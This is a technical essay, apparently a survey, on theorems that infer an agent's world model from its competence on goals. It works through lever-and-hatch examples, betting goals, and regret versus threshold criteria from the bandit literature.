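Richens and colleagues chose their class of goals so that an observer can recover every transition probability. A basic goal consists of a set of desired state-action pairs and a requirement that one of them occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequence* requires the agent to achieve several basic goals in order. An *alternative* requires it to complete any one of several sequences, and its goal depth is that of the longest sequence.

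Their example is a robot that must deal with a broken machine. It can repair the machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that must each have the right result, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed, so the robot should look for the engineer if the repair is difficult and attempt the repair if the engineer is hard to find.

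When a sequence requires the agent to "eventually pull A from Ready, then have the hatch Open at the next step", only the first pull of A from Ready counts. If the hatch jams on that pull, the agent fails the whole sequence, even if a later pull opens it. Without this rule, the agent could achieve nearly every goal in the lever world with certainty by retrying, and we could infer nothing about *p* from its success.

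The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that does not randomize. It may use the whole history of states and actions. For every goal ψ of depth at most *n*, it must satisfy

*P*(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × *P*(best possible policy achieves ψ).

So the agent's normalized regret is at most δ on every goal in the class. Richens and colleagues make no other assumptions about the agent, such as how it was trained or whether its preferences are consistent.

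The success probabilities in this condition are the real ones, which distinguishes the result from older theorems about rational choice. Leonard Savage showed in the mid-twentieth century that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. The beliefs may be completely wrong. One can even find beliefs and a utility function that fit an agent choosing at random. An agent that really does achieve a wide range of goals can't be wrong in this way about the things its success depends on. (If the condition used success as predicted by the agent's own model, Richens and colleagues note, the same method would recover that model and not the true environment.)

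A similar limit applies to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goal from its policy and a known environment. An observer can fully determine the goal only by seeing the agent's optimal policy in several environments. Here the observer knows the goal and tries to infer the environment, and seeing the policy for one goal isn't enough.

### Betting on how often the hatch opens

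The proof gives the agent a series of either-or bets about a single transition. Let *p* = 0.7, and suppose an observer who doesn't know this wants to estimate it. The hatch is Jammed at the start. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

- pull A first, and then have the hatch open *at most* *k* times in 20 pulls of A from Ready, or
- pull B first, and then have the hatch open *more than* *k* times in 20 pulls of A from Ready.

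Both levers return a jammed hatch to Ready, so the first pull only marks which side of the bet the agent has taken and doesn't affect the hatch's later chance of opening. The agent then has to make the 20 pulls and cannot change the odds. The number of openings, *X*, has a binomial distribution with 20 trials and success probability *p*. The first side succeeds with probability *P*(*X* ≤ *k*) and the second with probability *P*(*X* > *k*).

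| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Regret of choosing the worse side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

An optimal agent bets on "more than *k*" up to *k* = 13 and on "at most *k*" from *k* = 14. The observer asks for the agent's first action at each value of *k* and notes *k*\*, the lowest value at which the agent pulls A. Here *k*\* = 14, which gives an estimate of 14/20 = 0.7. Nobody has to carry out the 20 pulls. Since the agent switches only once, the observer can instead find *k*\* in about five questions by repeatedly halving the range of *k*.

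The estimate is exactly right only by coincidence. An optimal agent would switch at 14 for any *p* between about 0.67 and 0.72, so the observer can conclude from 20 pulls only that *p* lies in that range.

Now let the agent have a regret of up to δ = 0.3. At *k* = 14, choosing the worse side gives a regret of 0.29, which is allowed. At 13 the regret would be 0.36, and at 15 it would be 0.69, so the agent must choose the better side. It therefore switches at 14 or 15, and the estimate is 0.70 or 0.75, off by at most 1/20. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from *k*\* before dividing, which would give 0.675 or 0.725 and reduce the largest error to 1/40.) A switch at 14 is now compatible with any *p* from about 0.65 to 0.74.

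The general proof has the same steps. If the agent bets on "at most" at *k*\* and on "more than" at *k*\* − 1, the regret bound implies that

*P*(*X* ≤ *k*\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)  and  *P*(*X* ≥ *k*\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For an optimal agent the right-hand side is 1/2, so *k*\* is a median of *X*. For δ = 0.3 it is about 0.41, so *k*\* may be off center, but a substantial part of the distribution must still lie on each side of it. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, so *k*\* is within √(*Np*(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ)) of the mean *Np*, where *N* is the number of pulls. Dividing this distance by *N* bounds the error of the estimate.

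Theorem 1 states the result in terms of goal depth. Each counted pull needs two sub-goals, one for pulling A from Ready and one for the result, and the first action adds another. *N* pulls therefore have a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1, which is 41 in the example. For an agent with regret at most δ on all goals up to depth *n*, the observer can recover every transition probability with an error of at most

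√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.12, more than twice the largest error that can occur. It is conservative because it has to hold for every agent and environment. Richens and colleagues also show that, for small δ and large *n*, the error shrinks like δ/√*n* + 1/*n*, which is faster than the formula implies.

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for *p* = 0.7, the observer needs bets on 3,000 pulls if δ = 0.3, and on 21,000 if δ = 0.9. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the possible success probability on very deep goals must therefore have a very accurate model encoded in its policy. Such an agent is hard to imagine, though, and a premise about goals with 42,001 steps doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by competence.

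The bound also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose lever A jams the hatch once in 100 pulls. In 20 pulls the most likely number of jams is zero, so an agent that thinks jams never happen will make the same bets as one that knows the true rate, and will have no regret on any of them. The bets therefore can't be used to distinguish the two agents at this depth, though other goals of the same depth can. For example, if lever B opens the hatch half the time, a jam on a single pull of A is about ten times as likely as ten openings in a row from B, but an agent that thinks A never jams would choose the openings. When a rare event matters, as with accidents, a premise limited to the counting bets needs longer sequences or extra goals that test for it.

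### Agents with only immediate goals

An agent that only has to satisfy goals about the next state reveals much less. By Theorem 2, even if the agent is optimal for every such goal, an observer can't bound any transition probability more tightly than between 0 and 1.

To act optimally on these goals, the agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of desired next states. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every action is a best action, so every such list is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. So whatever the agent's list, the observer can't rule out that the hatch opens 1% of the time with either lever, or 99% of the time.

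The list still contains comparisons, so Richens and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that agents of this kind don't need a world model. If the agent pulls A for "Open next", then *p* is at least as large as *q*, which excludes half of all pairs. If the observer also knows one of the two, as in the example with *q* = 0.5, the comparison limits the other. The theorem shows only that the policy alone does not determine any single probability.

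The bets get around this by separating the agent's choice from the event it is about. With an immediate goal, the agent can only compare what lever A does with what lever B does. In a bet, the agent uses its first pull only to give its answer, and both sides of the bet concern lever A. Even a bet on a single pull ("at most 0 openings" or "more than 0"), which has depth 3, shows whether *p* is above or below one half, even if *q* is unknown.

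### How few goals are enough

The premise of Theorem 1 covers all goals up to a certain depth, but the proof uses very few of them. For each transition, it uses one bet per value of *k*, about 20 in the example. A full model requires these bets for every combination of state, action and next state. The lever world has 18 combinations, so about 360 bets are enough. The observer could skip the bets about pulls from Open and Jammed if it already knew the results of those pulls.

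Transition probabilities are enough, in principle, to calculate a good policy for any goal. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that if an agent is competent on a small set of simple tasks, its policy contains enough information for every other task. The agent may still be unable to perform those other tasks. An agent trained only on these bets might answer all of them correctly and still pull the wrong lever when asked to open the hatch.

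The bets are few, but each is very complicated to write out. The class of goals has no symbol for "at most 14 out of 20", so the goal must list every acceptable order of openings and jams as a separate alternative. The two sides together contain all 2²⁰ orders, more than a million. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives the *width* of a goal and proves that a width of 2 is enough.

In the simpler bets, the agent chooses between *r* openings in a row, with probability *p*ʳ, and *s* jams in a row, with probability (1 − *p*)ˢ. For *p* = 0.7, three openings have probability 0.34 and a single jam has probability 0.30, so an optimal agent prefers the three openings. Four openings have probability 0.24, so it prefers the jam to those. From these two choices the observer can conclude that *p* lies between 0.68 and 0.72. This is slightly more precise than the result from the bets on 20 pulls,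 and no goal involves more than four pulls. Richens and colleagues already used such bets in a simplified algorithm for their experiments, but with weaker guarantees. Cifuentes proved that, for every fixed δ below one half, the error shrinks like log *n*/*n* with goal depth *n*, compared with 1/√*n* in the main bound of Theorem 1. The number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to *n*.

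The improvement comes from how fast the probability of a run falls with its length. For *p* = 0.7, each additional opening multiplies it by 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.3 may choose a side that is 0.7 times as likely as the other, so its switching point can be off by one opening, however long the runs are. In the original bets, the possible error in *k*\* grows with the square root of the number of pulls.

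However, to find *p* more precisely, the observer has to use longer runs, which hardly ever happen. A run of 16 openings has a probability of 0.33%, and a run of 5 jams has a probability of 0.24%. A premise that includes the goal of comparing them requires the agent to choose well between two options that will almost certainly fail. This is easy for an agent that knows *p* and can do the arithmetic, but ordinary experience would give an agent little reason to learn how.

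*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) weakens the premise in two other ways. First, it requires competence only with the agent's *affordances*, the actions that are available to the agent and reliably do what they are meant to do. For example, picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block but not for one across the room. The conclusion is then limited to a partial model that covers only these combinations of state and action. If lever B were behind glass, the agent's policy would not need to contain anything about *q*, however competent the agent was.

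Second, the agent may fail badly on some tasks. Its success probability must be within ζ of the best possible on most tasks, and the probability that it falls short of this on any given task must be at most η. (The loss ζ is a difference between two probabilities, whereas δ is a fraction.) The observer then can't rely on the first switch. Suppose the agent in our example answers every bet correctly except at *k* = 5, where it wrongly bets on "at most". The original algorithm would stop there and estimate *p* as about 0.25. Khetarpal and colleagues instead choose the switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers. Switching at 14 disagrees with one answer and switching at 5 disagrees with eight, so the estimate remains 0.7.

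For bets on *N* pulls, they prove that the chance of an error larger than φ + ε is at most

ρ^(*N*ε) / (1 − ρ),  where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(*N*(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(η(1 − η)).

With 1,000 pulls, ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, φ is about 0.017, and the chance that the error exceeds φ by 0.01 or more is below 0.1%.

This guarantee depends on an assumption that seems unrealistic, namely that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. An agent that is wrong about lever A will be wrong about it every time. If it believes that *p* = 0.5, it will switch at 10 and give the wrong answer for *k* = 10, 11, 12 and 13. It is then right on four fifths of the bets, and its answers fit a single switching point perfectly, but the estimate is 0.5. Longer bets wouldn't help, since with 1,000 pulls the agent would be wrong on the 200 values of *k* from 500 to 699. The method protects against scattered slips and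 not against mistaken beliefs, which are the more likely source of failure in an agent that has a model. (The robot experiments in the same paper are about using language models to plan more efficiently and don't test this theorem.)

### Are betting goals natural to demand?

Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals in Theorem 1 "feels unnatural", and prefer reward maximization because it is the standard way to state goals in reinforcement learning.

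There is a good case for allowing goals with alternatives in general. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of providing dinner, either by ordering a delivery and collecting it or by buying groceries, cooking and serving the meal. Richens and colleagues mention a doctor who can diagnose a patient or refer the patient to a specialist. People make such choices all the time, and anyone who chooses well must have some idea of which course is more likely to work. *Linear temporal logic*, the formal language that Richens and colleagues use, is also common in robotics for giving instructions, and researchers have trained agents to follow new instructions written in it.

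But the proof uses goals in which the agent makes one meaningful decision, at the start, and then performs a long routine whose outcome it can't influence. Cifuentes points out that after the first action the agent can move at random and still be optimal, as long as there is no time limit. Such a goal is a question about a probability, *p*, written as a task. If we assume that the agent answers such questions correctly, we can find *p* by asking, so on this view the premise already contains most of the conclusion.

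The objection is weaker if the agent is supposed to be general. If someone claims that a system can carry out any instruction in a given language, the bets are among those instructions, so the claim is false if the system can't handle them. The theorem then shows a consequence of the claim that wasn't obvious. But for a system known to be good only at the tasks people give it, we have no reason to think the premise holds. For example, an experienced operator might open the hatch more reliably than anyone and still be very bad at judging whether it will open more than 13 times in 20.

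More ordinary goals can sometimes reveal *p* too. Suppose the hatch leads to a storeroom with two other entrances, a side door that is unlocked on 60% of days and a back door that is unlocked on 75%. The agent has time to try only one way in. If it prefers the hatch to the side door and the back door to the hatch, *p* is between 0.6 and 0.75. Each further entrance with different odds would narrow the range. But this method works only if the observer knows the odds for the doors and the environment contains enough doors. The counting bets avoid both requirements because both sides of each bet depend on the same unknown *p*. There is therefore a trade-off between goals that resemble what people want from an agent and goals that let an observer measure any transition to any precision.

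### New goals and new environments

An observer can recover a model from an agent that handles varied environments or from one that handles varied goals, but the models differ. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs more causal knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals.

Suppose the hatch has a lamp that is lit when, and only when, the hatch is open. The state now has two parts, and pulling lever A leads to "open and lit" with probability 0.7 and to "jammed and dark" with probability 0.3. Opening the hatch could close a switch that turns on the lamp, or the current through the lamp could release the hatch. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

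An agent that knows these probabilities can do as well as possible at any goal in this environment, such as lighting the lamp or opening the hatch more than 13 times in 20, without knowing which part controls the other. So no premise about goals in a fixed environment can imply that the agent knows this.

Now suppose someone cuts the wire to the lamp. If the hatch controls the lamp, the hatch will still open 70% of the time. If the lamp's current releases the hatch, the hatch will never open again, and an agent that wants to get through should look for another way. Choosing correctly after such a change requires knowing the causal direction between the lamp and the hatch, which is why Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments can recover it. Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, because they specify what the agent's actions lead to at the next step, but they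 don't determine how events within the same step depend on each other.

Richens and colleagues say that handling new environments requires "strictly more knowledge" than handling new goals. This is true if the two premises concern the same variables, but the theorem about changed environments assumes a single utility function and covers only the variables that influence it. If the hatch controls the lamp and the agent cares only about the hatch, it can ignore the lamp in every altered environment, but an agent that must also light the lamp on request can't. Varying the environment gives deeper knowledge of what matters for one goal, while varying the goals gives broader knowledge of how the unaltered environment behaves. A premise meant to support both conclusions would have to vary the environment and the goals.

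### Goals that arrive after the evidence

In the theorems so far, the observer learns about the environment by asking the agent about many goals. Varied goals can also show what an agent must keep in its memory. Wentworth uses them to repair the good regulator theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, where the regulator must decide what to remember before it learns which "game" it will play.

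In the lever example, let *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, and add a lever C that also opens the hatch 70% of the time. In the first round, the agent sees someone pull one of the levers but not what happens to the hatch. In the second round, it chooses between a sure payment and a prize of 1 if the hatch is open.

If the sure payment is always 0.4, the agent should choose the prize after any of the three levers, so it has nothing to remember. If the payment can also be 0.6, the agent should respond to that higher payment by choosing the prize after A or C and the payment after B, so it has to remember whether the lever was B. It never has to tell A from C, because the hatch is equally likely to be open after either, so the best choice is the same whatever the payment.

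The general proof has these two halves. The agent's *posterior* consists of the probabilities it should assign to the system's states after the first round. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the best strategy is the same for both, and a memory that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors and the best action differs in at least one possible game, the memory must distinguish them. So if the set of games includes such a game for every pair of different posteriors, the memory corresponds one to one with the posterior. The sure payment works like the number *k* in the bets on 20 pulls, because each value separates the probabilities above it from those below it.

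The number of games needed depends on how many posteriors are possible. The example has only two, 0.7 and 0.5, so one payment between them is enough. If the first round could leave the agent with any probability, there would have to be a payment between any two probabilities.

It also matters that the agent sees the lever before it learns the game. If it knew from the start that the payment would be 0.6, it could decide as soon as it saw the lever and remember only its decision, even if there were ten levers with ten different probabilities. An agent that receives a new goal each day, but always before it looks at the world, could succeed at all of them without storing a posterior. A premise about many goals must therefore specify when the agent learns its goal if it is to support a conclusion about memory.

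Finally, the games alone don't force the memory to contain the posterior and nothing else. An agent with plenty of storage could play just as well by keeping a complete recording of the first round and working out the odds once it knows the payment. Wentworth excludes such an agent by requiring that the regulator store as little information as possible while still playing optimally, which is a condition on the agent's resources rather than its success.

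## Scoring success by regret or by a threshold

A competence premise must state how well the agent has to do, as well as which environments and goals it covers. The theorems about world models compare the agent with the best possible one, while most practical tests set a pass mark. Let *V* be the probability that the agent achieves its goal and *V*\* the highest probability that any policy could reach. Normalized regret is δ = 1 − *V*/*V*\*, and a success threshold τ requires *V* ≥ τ. *Additive regret* is the difference *V*\* − *V*. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time when 70% is possible has an additive regret of 0.2 and a normalized regret of about 0.29.

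Checking a threshold requires only the agent's success rate, but calculating either kind of regret also requires finding or estimating *V*\*. That value depends on what the best agent knows. If a coin toss decides which lever works 70% of the time and which works 50%, an agent that sees the coin can succeed 70% of the time, but one that doesn't can succeed only 60% of the time. Anyone stating a premise about regret must specify which of these agents sets the standard.

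### The three rules on the same levers

For one goal in one known environment, the choice of rule makes no real difference, because a regret of at most δ is the same requirement as a threshold of (1 − δ)*V*\*. The rules set different requirements when the same number is used for many environments or goals. The table shows how often an agent with the goal "Open next" may pull B, the worse lever, under each rule. The limit on additive regret is 0.07, which matches δ = 0.1 in the first row.

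| Levers | Threshold of 0.5 | Additive regret at most 0.07 | Normalized regret at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.5 | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.2 | No agent passes | 70% | 30% |
| *p* = 0.52, *q* = 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an agent that always pulls B passes the threshold, although it loses more than a quarter of the achievable successes. In the second row, even the best agent fails the threshold, as does an agent that always pulls B. A regret bound can still distinguish them, because always pulling B loses a third of the achievable successes. In the third row, always pulling B has a normalized regret of 0.02/0.52, which is below 0.04, so the regret bounds allow it too.

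A threshold higher than the average reward of the second-best option makes only the best option acceptable, as *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) points out. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, put the threshold halfway between the two best options, which makes meeting it equivalent to optimizing. For the levers in the first row, this threshold would be 0.6. But placing it there requires already knowing how good both levers are, and no single threshold works for the first two rows, because it would have to be above 0.5 for the first and at most 0.3 for the second. An agent could also meet the 0.6 threshold by tossing a coin between the levers in the first row, since their success rates of 0.7 and 0.5 average to exactly 0.6.

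Additive and normalized regret differ most when success is rare. With *p* = 0.7, betting on 5 jams in a row (0.24%) instead of 16 openings in a row (0.33%) gives an additive regret of less than 0.001, so a limit of 0.01 would permit either bet. The normalized regret is 0.27, which exceeds that limit. With additive regret, the agent could choose almost anything on the goals with the most steps, so proofs that use such goals need normalized regret.

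Normalized regret has its own weakness when failure is rare. If lever A opens the hatch 99% of the time and lever B 98%, always pulling B has a regret of about 0.01, even though B fails twice as often. A threshold of 98.5%, or a score that compares failure rates, might work better for a premise about safety.

### From regret to a limit on wrong choices

The percentages in the last column of the table follow from Nayebi's Lemma 1, which applies to any choice between two options. Suppose the better option succeeds with probability *u* and the worse with probability *v*, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability *w*. Then

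*V* = (1 − *w*)*u* + *wv* = *u* − *w*(*u* − *v*).

No mixture of the two can beat the better option, so *V*\* = *u*, and

δ = 1 − *V*/*V*\* = *w* × (*u* − *v*)/*u*.

An agent with regret at most δ therefore chooses the worse option with probability at most δ*u*/(*u* − *v*). For levers of 0.7 and 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 × 0.7/0.2 = 0.35. Always choosing the worse option gives a regret of (*u* − *v*)/*u*, so the agent can do this if (*u* − *v*)/*u* is no larger than δ.

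In the either-or bets that observers use to recover a world model, the two success probabilities add up to 1. We can write them as ½ + *m* and ½ − *m*, where *m* is the *margin*, and the formula becomes

δ = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

The factor after *w* grows with *m*. Let *c*(γ) be its value at *m* = γ, which is the constant in Nayebi's result about memory. Then on every bet with a margin of at least γ, the agent picks the wrong side with probability at most δ/*c*(γ). For example, take the bets on 20 pulls with *p* = 0.7 and let δ = 0.1. The hatch has a 77% chance of opening more than 12 times, so the agent may pick the wrong side of that bet at most 14% of the time. It has a 42% chance of opening more than 14 times, which gives a smaller margin and raises the limit to 35%.

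Since regret can't constrain bets that are nearly even, a proof has to deal with them separately. Nayebi lets the agent do anything on bets with a margin below γ and shows that there are few of them. For bets on *N* pulls, their number is at most

2*t*√(*Np*(1 − *p*)) + 2,  where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

There are *N* + 1 bets, so the share that are nearly even shrinks like 1/√*N*. With 20 pulls and γ = 0.1, the formula allows up to about 7 nearly even bets out of 21, but only the bet on more than 14 openings is that close to even. A smaller γ exempts fewer bets but weakens the limit on the rest.

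How much a near-tie matters also depends on the goal. Suppose an agent can't tell lever A, which opens with probability 0.52, from lever B, which opens with probability 0.5. It loses very little on the goal "Open next". For the goal "at least 501 openings in 1,000 pulls", always pulling A succeeds 89% of the time and always pulling B 49%, so always pulling B has a regret of 0.45. A premise with longer goals can therefore rule out an agent that confuses two similar levers.

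Another way to avoid near-ties is to change what the agent compares the lever with. Nayebi considers bets in which the agent chooses between an uncertain event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If *p* = 0.52, preferring a lottery that wins 25% of the time to lever A has a regret of 0.52, so a competent agent will rarely do it. An observer can offer *K* lotteries with evenly spaced odds and estimate *p* from how often, on average, the agent prefers the lever. The squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4*K*²), where δ is now the average regret over the lotteries. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the estimate is off by at most 0.15, which is too rough to show whether lever A is better than a lever that wins half the time.

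### When a threshold forces an agent to use information

A threshold requires an agent to use information about its environment only if the threshold is higher than the success rate of the best uninformed policy. Suppose again that a coin toss decides which lever opens the hatch 70% of the time and which 50%. Without any clue to the result of the toss, every policy succeeds 60% of the time, so an agent can meet a threshold of 0.6 without knowing which lever is better. To meet a higher threshold, up to the maximum achievable 0.7, the agent must find out something about the levers. To reach 0.65, for example, it must pull the better lever 75% of the time.

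Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, proved a general result of this kind. They asked how well a robot can possibly perform with given sensors, whatever its algorithm and however much computing power it has. Let *R*₀ be the best average reward that the robot could get with its sensors switched off, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *I* be the *mutual information* between the sensor readings and the state of the world, which is the number of bits by which the readings reduce uncertainty about the state. For a single decision, any average reward *r* above *R*₀ that the robot can achieve satisfies

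*r* log(*r*/*R*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *R*₀)) ≤ *I*.

The left side is zero at *r* = *R*₀ and grows as *r* rises above it, so a higher threshold requires more information. The inequality also holds if we treat the robot's action as the sensor reading. The action must therefore carry at least this many bits of information about the state, and information from sensors that the robot ignores doesn't count toward this minimum.

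For the levers, we can score pulling the worse one as 0 and pulling the better one as 1. An uninformed agent then scores 0.5, and an agent that succeeds 65% of the time scores 0.75, which requires 0.19 bits. Using the success rates of 0.6 and 0.65 directly in the formula would give only 0.008 bits, a correct but much weaker bound.

Majumdar and colleagues describe a drone that has to fly between obstacles. If one fixed sequence of moves always avoids them, the drone can do well with an almost useless depth sensor. Similarly, if lever A is always the better one, the policy "always pull A" passes every threshold that any agent can pass, so a threshold is no better than a regret bound at ruling out this policy.

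### Less information for a larger tolerated loss

Between knowing nothing and choosing perfectly, the amount of information an agent needs depends on how much loss the premise tolerates. Researchers have worked this out for *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, use *rate-distortion theory*, which studies how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. In their version, the environment takes the place of the message and the agent's action takes the place of the compressed copy. The *rate-distortion function* is

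*R*(*D*) is the smallest mutual information between the environment and the action among all ways of choosing the action that keep average additive regret at or below *D*.

For the coin-toss levers, the agent loses 0.2 whenever it pulls the wrong one, and we can calculate the function exactly.

| Tolerated loss *D* | Success rate | Pulls of the better lever | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
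| 0 | 0.70 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.08 | 0.62 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 50% | 0 bits |

Accepting a mistake on one pull in ten almost halves the information needed. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) note that a rate-distortion function is convex and always falls as the tolerated loss grows, so the first small increase in tolerated loss reduces the information needed the most. This bears on the question, left open by Harwood and colleagues, of how much a nearly optimal policy reveals about its environment. In this example, a policy that loses 0.02 on average can carry as little as 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for an optimal one.

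The saving can be much larger when there are many options. Russo and Van Roy consider *K* options whose rewards are fixed numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Identifying the best one takes log *K* bits, or about 20 bits for a million options. After *t* tries, the chance of having found it is at most *t*/*K*. An agent that will accept any option within 0.1 of the best can try them in order and expect to find one after about 10 tries, however many options there are. Identifying the first such option takes only about 4.7 bits.

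An agent that insists on the best option can do badly when there are a huge number of options. *Thompson sampling*, a popular method, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Some untried option is almost certainly better than any the agent has tried, so the agent keeps trying new options and never uses the good ones it has found. Russo and Van Roy compare Thompson sampling's total regret with that of a version that settles for a good enough option. If each round counts 99% as much as the previous one, Thompson sampling has a total regret of 50, while the other version has at most 10.

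Russo and Van Roy also study problems in which the number of options may be infinite and the reward depends linearly on *d* unknown, normally distributed numbers. They prove that *R*(*D*) is at most (*d*/2) log(1 + *C*/*D*²), where *C* depends on the spread of those numbers and the size of the set of actions. Halving the tolerated loss *D* raises this limit by at most one bit per unknown number.

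Arumugam and Van Roy built an agent that decides for itself how much to learn. It looks for a way of choosing that minimizes

(bits needed) + β × (average squared loss),

where the designer sets β. When β is close to zero, the agent hardly learns anything and chooses at random. When β is very large, it behaves like Thompson sampling. In simulated bandit problems, agents with intermediate values often settled on good options in fewer rounds than it took to find the best one. Some even found the best option sooner than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy explain this by the gap between the best and second-best options. If the tolerated loss is small enough compared with that gap, the agent still has to end up with the best option, but it has less to learn about the others.

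A similar trade-off holds for total regret over many rounds. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) shows that if an agent gathers at most *R* bits while choosing among *K* options for *T* rounds, its worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(*TK* log *K*/*R*). Four times as much information halves this bound. With no information, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the coin-toss levers, an uninformed agent loses an average of 100 openings per 1,000 pulls.

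All these results give a lower bound on the information an agent's choices must contain. The agent may know much more, but a premise with a generous tolerance can support only a weak conclusion about what it knows.

### Why Altair measures the distance from ideal performance

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses the gap from ideal performance because a rising cutoff on raw performance would eventually exclude every policy. For example, an agent that starts at a Ready hatch can open it at most five times in ten steps, so no policy can meet a cutoff of six. Measuring the gap also adjusts the requirement to the environment, which helps in cases like the second row of the table of levers, where a threshold of 0.5 excludes every policy.

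The change doesn't make the test harder for trivial policies to pass. Altair notes that the formalism doesn't specify how difficult the performance measure is, and that a policy might reach the maximum on an easy one by getting only its first few actions right. If both levers open the hatch 90% of the time, every policy has zero regret on "Open next". Low regret is evidence of agent structure only if policies without that structure would have higher regret.

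### The case for thresholds

People often judge tasks by whether the result is good enough, and the best possible result may be unknown. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a cloud service operator who wants at least 99% of requests to finish within a time limit but doesn't need to find the best possible configuration. Retailers aim to have products in stock 90 to 95% of the time, because working out the ideal stock levels is difficult and expensive. Some evaluations of AI agents also fix a success rate and measure how long a task the agent can complete at that rate.

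Learning to meet a threshold can also be easier than learning which option is best. Feng and colleagues add up only the amounts by which the agent's choices fall below the threshold. Their algorithm runs an ordinary learning method for a while, picks one of the options it has tried, and tests that option repeatedly. It then keeps using the option until the evidence no longer supports an average reward above the threshold. If some option exceeds the threshold, the expected total shortfall stays below a fixed number however long the agent runs, whereas ordinary regret usually keeps growing, if only logarithmically. The bound is larger when the best option is only slightly above the threshold, because confirming that the option is good enough then takes more trials.

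If no option reaches the threshold, the algorithm keeps the ordinary regret guarantee of the learning method it uses. A competence premise could combine the rules in the same way by requiring

*V* ≥ the smaller of τ and (1 − δ)*V*\*.

Some agent can always satisfy this condition, even when the levers' success probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. But the condition also allows an agent that always pulls B when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5 and τ is 0.5, so the threshold must still be high enough to support the intended conclusion.

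An agent that pursues an unattainable threshold may never settle on an option. In the model that Shinriki and colleagues study, the agent values each option by its share of past choices times its average reward minus the threshold, and picks the option with the highest value. If levers A and B have average rewards of 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, both values are negative, and pulling a lever more often lowers its value. The agent therefore keeps switching, and in the long run it pulls A 60% of the time. Its normalized regret is 0.13, compared with zero for an agent that always pulls A, but neither agent meets the threshold. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that adjusting the threshold based on the evidence reduced regret.

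A premise with a threshold also needs a rule for whether good results can make up for bad ones. In a cloud service, for example, unusually fast responses tomorrow don't help users who get slow ones today. Feng and Ma (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, study agents with limited budgets and count each shortfall without letting later surpluses cancel it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an agent alternates between levers with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5. Its average success rate is exactly 0.6, but it falls short by 0.1 on every second pull, which adds up to 5 over 100 pulls. Feng and Ma point out that an algorithm can therefore have a small ordinary regret while its total shortfall grows in proportion to time.

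A high threshold can replace a regret bound. Since *V*\* is at most 1, an agent that succeeds at least 95% of the time on a goal has a normalized regret of at most 0.05 on it, without anyone having to calculate *V*\*. A theorem that assumes a regret bound then applies if the agent passes the threshold on every goal the theorem needs. This works for goals that a good agent can achieve almost every time, but not for goals that depend on long sequences of chance events, where even the best agent usually fails.

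A threshold of one half works for the either-or bets on how often the hatch opens, as long as the agent does not randomize. One side of each bet always has a probability of at least one half, so passing is always possible, and such an agent can pass only by choosing a side with at least that probability. An observer could therefore recover *p* from the agent's choices without calculating the best achievable score for any bet. An agent that may randomize can pass every bet by tossing a coin, and the observer would then learn nothing about *p* from its choices.

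## Combining scores by worst case or by average

A regret bound or a threshold applies to one goal in one environment. A premise that covers many goals or environments also needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can affect which of two agents counts as competent.

Suppose lever B opens the hatch 50% of the time in every world. Lever A opens it 70% of the time in 95% of worlds and 30% of the time in the other 5%. The agent has the goal "Open next", gets a single pull, and can't tell which kind of world it is in. The table gives its normalized regret relative to an agent that can tell, and so pulls A in the common worlds and B in the rare ones.

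| Policy | Common worlds | Rare worlds | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Always pull B | 0.29 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
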